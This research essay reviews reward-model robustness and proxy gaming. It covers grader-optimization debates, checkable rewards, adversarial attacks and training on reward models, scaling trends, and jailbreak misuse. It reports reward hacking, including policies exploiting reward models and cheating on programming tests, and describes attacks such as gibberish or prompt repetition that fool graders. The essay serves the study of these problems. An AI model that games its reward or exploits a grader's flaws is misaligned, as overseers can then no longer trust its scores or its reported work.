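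On this account, an agent's values don't need to be robust because they guide its search, and the agent isn't searching for inputs that maximize them. A person who loves candy would still love it after losing one of the many habits that make up this preference. An agent that wants to make diamonds and can think about its own reasoning would also try to avoid plans that trick it into believing it has made diamonds, since those plans produce fewer diamonds.

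Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how the second child got his values. People have to instill values somehow, and they can make mistakes. If they reward an AI system for showing them a picture of diamonds because they think the diamonds are real, the system may come to value pictures of diamonds. It will then pursue pictures without fooling any grader. Shah concluded that both designs face the same difficulty of accurately judging what an AI system has done. He also thought a grader could be good enough without being perfect, especially if it had access to the reasoning behind a plan and could reject plans that made the system much more capable without improving the grader.

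Steven Byrnes similarly objected that the conflict remained. If the programmer and the AI system understand "diamond" differently, the system's clever new way to make diamonds may look to the programmer like an exploit. Byrnes thought Turner's criticism applied mainly to simple graders that face a very large search and are never updated.

The two designs still need different things from a grader. A system that aims for a high grade needs a grader that is robust to every plan the system ever considers, including plans it thinks of after becoming far more capable, whereas a system with its own values needs accurate grades while those values are forming. Shah accepted this as an argument for the second design but doubted that it was decisive, because a system's values might also change for the worse as it became more capable.

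Turner explicitly excluded the use of a grader in training from his criticism, so his argument doesn't remove the need for accurate reward models. Training reinforces whatever scores highly, whether or not the policy is optimizing for a high score. But his argument does reduce the range of outputs on which the reward model has to be right, from every plan an agent could imagine to those that training might reinforce, which is close to Greenblatt's requirement.

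### Checkable rewards

Developers can also maximize a score that doesn't come from a learned model. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on a piece of code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such scores as rewards to train the reasoning abilities of the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It avoided learned reward models for these tasks partly because it had found that policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

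DeepSeek still used reward models in the last stage of training to judge whether answers were helpful and harmless, because those qualities have no simple test. It used them only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, since longer training against them could lead the policy to exploit them. Limiting optimization against a vulnerable proxy worked well enough to produce a useful model, but it also limited how much the policy could learn from the proxy.

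Checkable rewards are not automatically robust either, as the cheating on programming tasks at Anthropic shows. A set of tests is a proxy for correct code, but its flaws are easier to repair than a neural network's because a programmer can read the tests, find the loophole and close it. Nobody can inspect a neural network's scores in the same way.

For open-ended tasks, some developers use a language model to grade responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This makes the standard explicit, but the grader is still a learned proxy. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, had the model grade its own open-ended responses against rubrics, and kept updating the grader during training with the policy's latest results on checkable tasks. These updates correct the grader frequently without waiting for human feedback. The method works only to the extent that learning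 to judge mathematics and code also makes the grader better at judging work that no program can check, such as an essay.

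## Whether robustness research helps and whether it advances capabilities

Developers still rely on learned proxies to evaluate work that no program can check, so more robust proxies would be useful. But most robustness research has had the narrower aim of keeping image classifiers accurate when an attacker slightly changes the pixels. This research may not help protect a reward model, and if it does, it may also speed up progress in general capabilities.

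### From images to language

Hendrycks and a co-author recommended the field in a 2022 post but also listed four criticisms of it. Most papers studied particular small changes to images and ignored large distortions and unforeseen attacks. Little knowledge seemed to pass between image and text research. Robust models were much less accurate on ordinary inputs. Finally, two intelligent agents that can reason about each other might always collude, in which case a robust proxy would not restrain the system it scores.

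An ordinary reward model only outputs a score and can't bargain with the policy, so collusion is not a serious worry there. It could matter for monitors that are capable agents, but the post gives no argument that such agents would always collude.

The complaint about small image perturbations is stronger. One alignment researcher recalled rooms full of conference posters on such attacks, nearly all of which wrongly claimed to help AI safety. The field also has a poor record of producing robust defenses. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests broke most of the proposed defenses, often using attacks that already existed when the defense came out.

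*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models make robustness research harder. Researchers have to decide whether a freely written answer is harmful, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. When the paper was written, people could also still find better attacks than programs could. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack worked, but the same text may fool that model too.

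Schwinn and colleagues recommend working on smaller problems with measurable outcomes. Reward models may offer such a problem. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) counts an attack as successful if a response that people rejected ends up scoring higher than the one they chose. This is a clear test as long as the attacker's edits don't improve the rejected response.

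### Experiments on reward models

Tamber and colleagues tested whether a method from image research transfers to text. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, which a gradient can shift smoothly, as it can shift pixel values. The researchers trained a reward model to score responses correctly despite such shifts, and also tried training on edited text and combining the two methods. They then gave an attacker up to 512 steps to edit each rejected response. In a separate test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good response and checked whether its score rose.

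| Training of the reward model | Typos and simple word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Image-style | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The percentages are attack success rates. The image-style method barely lowered them. The combined method did better, mostly because it included edited text, but a patient attacker still usually succeeded. With the combined method, attacks using simple edits took an average of 276 steps, up from 98, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

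That may be enough to help when training a policy, which is a less focused search for flaws than an attack is. When Tamber and colleagues trained policies against hardened and unhardened reward models, hardening had a real but modest benefit. A language model judge preferred the policy from the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other in 39–43%, with the rest tied. The policies from hardened reward models also stayed closer to their starting model.

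A policy can also write something completely new, which small edits don't imitate. The attacking policy from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* came closer to this threat. The researchers trained it to write responses y with a high value of

R₁(y) − λR₂(y),

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is a second reward model and λ is usually greater than 1. They also required R₁ to score the response above an ordinary one. A low score from R₂ suggests that the response really is bad. Against three leading reward models, human judges confirmed 79–100% of these attacks, compared with 13–20% for an older method that swaps words for synonyms. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and another to responses with gibberish in the middle.

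The gap between human and language model judgments supports Rando and colleagues' warning about evaluation. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on one reward model, but the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. A researcher who relied on Llama 405B would have thought the reward model much safer than it was.

The researchers then added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the training data, labeled as worse than ordinary ones without human labeling, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting model for two to three times as many steps. The process took three times as much computing power as ordinary training. It also can't find mistakes that R₁ and R₂ share, and a defense that stops one attacker may fail against the next, as the experiments in Go showed.

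What carried over from image research here was adversarial training itself, without the limit on small changes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, kept something closer to that limit by assuming that a paraphrase deserves the same score as the original. They first applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect which of two responses is better. Merely swapping the format of the final answers to mathematics problems could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. They then trained a reward model to minimize

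(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²,

where s is the human score for response y, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets how much the agreement between the two matters. On difficult chat questions, the changes had cost an ordinary reward model 16.6 points of accuracy. They cost the new one 8.7.

This robustness may not survive a determined search. Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training hardly reduced the success of their attacks. Still, when Wu and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 64 responses or to choose training examples, a language model judge preferred the results to those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

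Another idea from image research is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, one can prove that no perturbation below a certain size would change it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapted this kind of guarantee by asking how much the reward model would have to change, instead of the input. Their training method compares several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. For each response they compute

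Δ = |A| / D,

where A is the response's score minus the group's average, and D is how far its internal representation lies from the group's average representation. Δ is the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that could move the response to the other side of the average. They multiply the response's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error they want to guard against.

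For example, suppose two responses each score 0.5 above average, and D is 1 for the first and 5 for the second. Their values of Δ are then 0.5 and 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training reinforces the first response less than usual and makes the second less likely despite its above-average score.

On a summarization task, this method raised a small policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60%, as judged by a gold model. For a larger policy that already won 89.9% of the time, the rate rose only to 91.2%. The method failed when the KL penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method they compared, which a developer without one could not do. The guarantee covers only small errors in one layer, whereas the 2e bound requires a limit on the reward model's error over everything the policy might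 write.

Some newer defenses draw little on image research. *HARVE* (2026) describes a method that finds directions in a reward model's internal representations that are associated with known exploits, then removes them from the final layer without further training. The method improved robustness in eight reward models and preserved their general ability. But it needs examples of the exploits, so it is better suited to repairing known flaws than to preventing new ones.

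### Robustness and scale

This research would be less necessary if larger models became robust on their own. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether they do, working at FAR.AI with classifiers of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Two of their six classification tasks used human comparisons of helpful or harmless answers, much like the data used to train a reward model. The attacks added a short string to the text.

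Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On movie reviews, attack success fell from nearly 100% for the smallest model in one family to under 20% for the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier FAR.AI post on the same project, reported that chance differences between training runs could matter more than doubling a model's size.

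Increasing model size seems to help most with superficial changes to the input. *FLUKE* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama on school mathematics problems. Its measure of unrobustness to spelling changes fell from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 2% at 70 billion, and stayed at 2% at 405 billion. For added or removed negations, it went from 22% to 17% to 18%. *FLUKE* did not choose its changes to the problems by searching for the models' weaknesses.

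Adversarial training improved robustness much more than model size alone. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, although each example took more computing power. But at every size, doubling both sides' computing power helped the attacker more than the defender. This advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually have the advantage at very large sizes, though this extrapolates from models far smaller than today's best.

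A defense's effectiveness also depends on which attacks it was trained against. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial strings at the end of the text. The larger models also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. A policy that writes a whole response can make much larger changes than moving a string. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) called adversarial training "low hanging fruit" for leading developers, but said it would have to become orders of magnitude more efficient to be a viable defense.

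### Effects on general capabilities

In the 2022 post, Hendrycks and his co-author thought that robustness research did little to advance capabilities. Nearly all the methods for images failed to improve ordinary accuracy, and adversarial training greatly reduced it. Automated attacks on text did not improve general capabilities much either. They made an exception for adversarial examples that people write for text models, which did seem to improve general capabilities, likely because people trying to fool a model often write questions that require real understanding.

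The loss of accuracy is reassuring because a method that makes models worse at ordinary tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress. But it also gives developers a reason not to use the method. Some critics instead call adversarial training mainly a way to boost capabilities. It removes errors that developers can see, but others may remain undetected.

The experiments on reward models mostly support the 2022 claim. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, accuracy on a standard test rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The combined method of Tamber and colleagues lowered average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%. Paraphrase training lowered Wu and colleagues' scores by 1.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the type of question. None of this looks like a large gain in capability, and the losses are too small to deter developers.

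In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, proposed a more general check. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, so they measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capabilities. They collected many models' scores on capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests that best captures how the models differ, known as the first principal component, and used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. For chat models, this component accounted for about 71% of the variation in test scores. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by capabilities score and their rankings on each safety benchmark. They called a correlation below 40% low.

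Such a correlation shows whether more capable models do better on a benchmark, but not whether research aimed at the benchmark makes models more capable. If more capable models cope better with typos, for example, scores on a typo benchmark would correlate highly with capabilities, but a spelling corrector that raised every model's score would add little to their capabilities. Conversely, a technique could improve both robustness and reasoning even if existing models show no link between them. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important for safety, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A better way to find out whether a method advances capabilities is to compare the same model with and without it, as the reward model experiments did.

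### More training against a better proxy

Even that comparison can miss the most important effect, which is on the policies trained with the reward model. Those policies may improve while the reward model's own accuracy hardly changes. If a more robust reward model lets developers train for longer before quality falls, the intended benefit may itself be a capability gain. The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted are consistent with this, since weaker overoptimization gives a higher peak.

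Human preference is also hard to separate from general capability. Ren and colleagues found that two popular measures of how much people like a chat model's answers correlated 62% and 79% with general capabilities. A policy that earns higher scores from an accurate judge will probably become more useful in general.

So far, robustness research has advanced capabilities only a little. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the policy's peak performance rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality did not collapse when training continued. The method therefore protects developers who don't know when to stop training, but adds little capability for those who do. The capability gain could be larger for skills that take much longer to train. For example, DeepSeek might not have needed to cut short its training on tasks without an automatic check if its reward models had been more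 robust.

Whether this makes the research harmful depends on what developers would do without it. A robust reward model makes the result safer if developers would have trained just as hard against a fragile one, but it removes their reason for caution if they would have held back. Companies have commercial incentives to fix reward models, as Greenblatt emphasized, and would do some of the work anyway, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of additional safety research.

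FAR.AI responds to this concern by aiming to narrow the gap between average and worst-case performance. Suppose a reward model judges 90% of ordinary responses correctly but only 20% of those written to fool it. Research that raises the second figure and leaves the first alone is less likely to amount to general capabilities work. This is a sensible way to choose projects, and it would rule out much work that simply makes reward models more accurate. It doesn't remove the problem, though, because training pushes a policy toward the reward model's worst errors, and fixing those errors is what allows more training.

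### A crowded field and the case from misuse

Safety researchers also have to consider how much they would add. In a talk, Gleave repeated an estimate of 10,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Hendrycks and his co-author gave the area their lowest rating for neglectedness in their 2022 post. One more defense against small image perturbations is therefore unlikely to matter much. The case for joining the field is strongest for work on reward models, which is much newer and in which a few groups have already produced useful results with modest resources.

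In 2023, the AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that robustness deserves at most 5–10% of safety researchers' output. His main reason for giving it that much was misuse rather than proxy gaming. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause serious harm, and people look for prompts that get around the refusals. Gleave warned that fairly simple tricks may still work on the first models able to assist with large-scale harm.

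Misuse is a more straightforward reason to study robustness than proxy gaming is, because it involves a real attacker, who may need to succeed only once. A developer can't count on new feedback to correct the model before the damage is done, as it often can when a policy exploits a reward model during training. But preventing misuse would not necessarily make proxies safer, because a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still give a high score to a bad essay.
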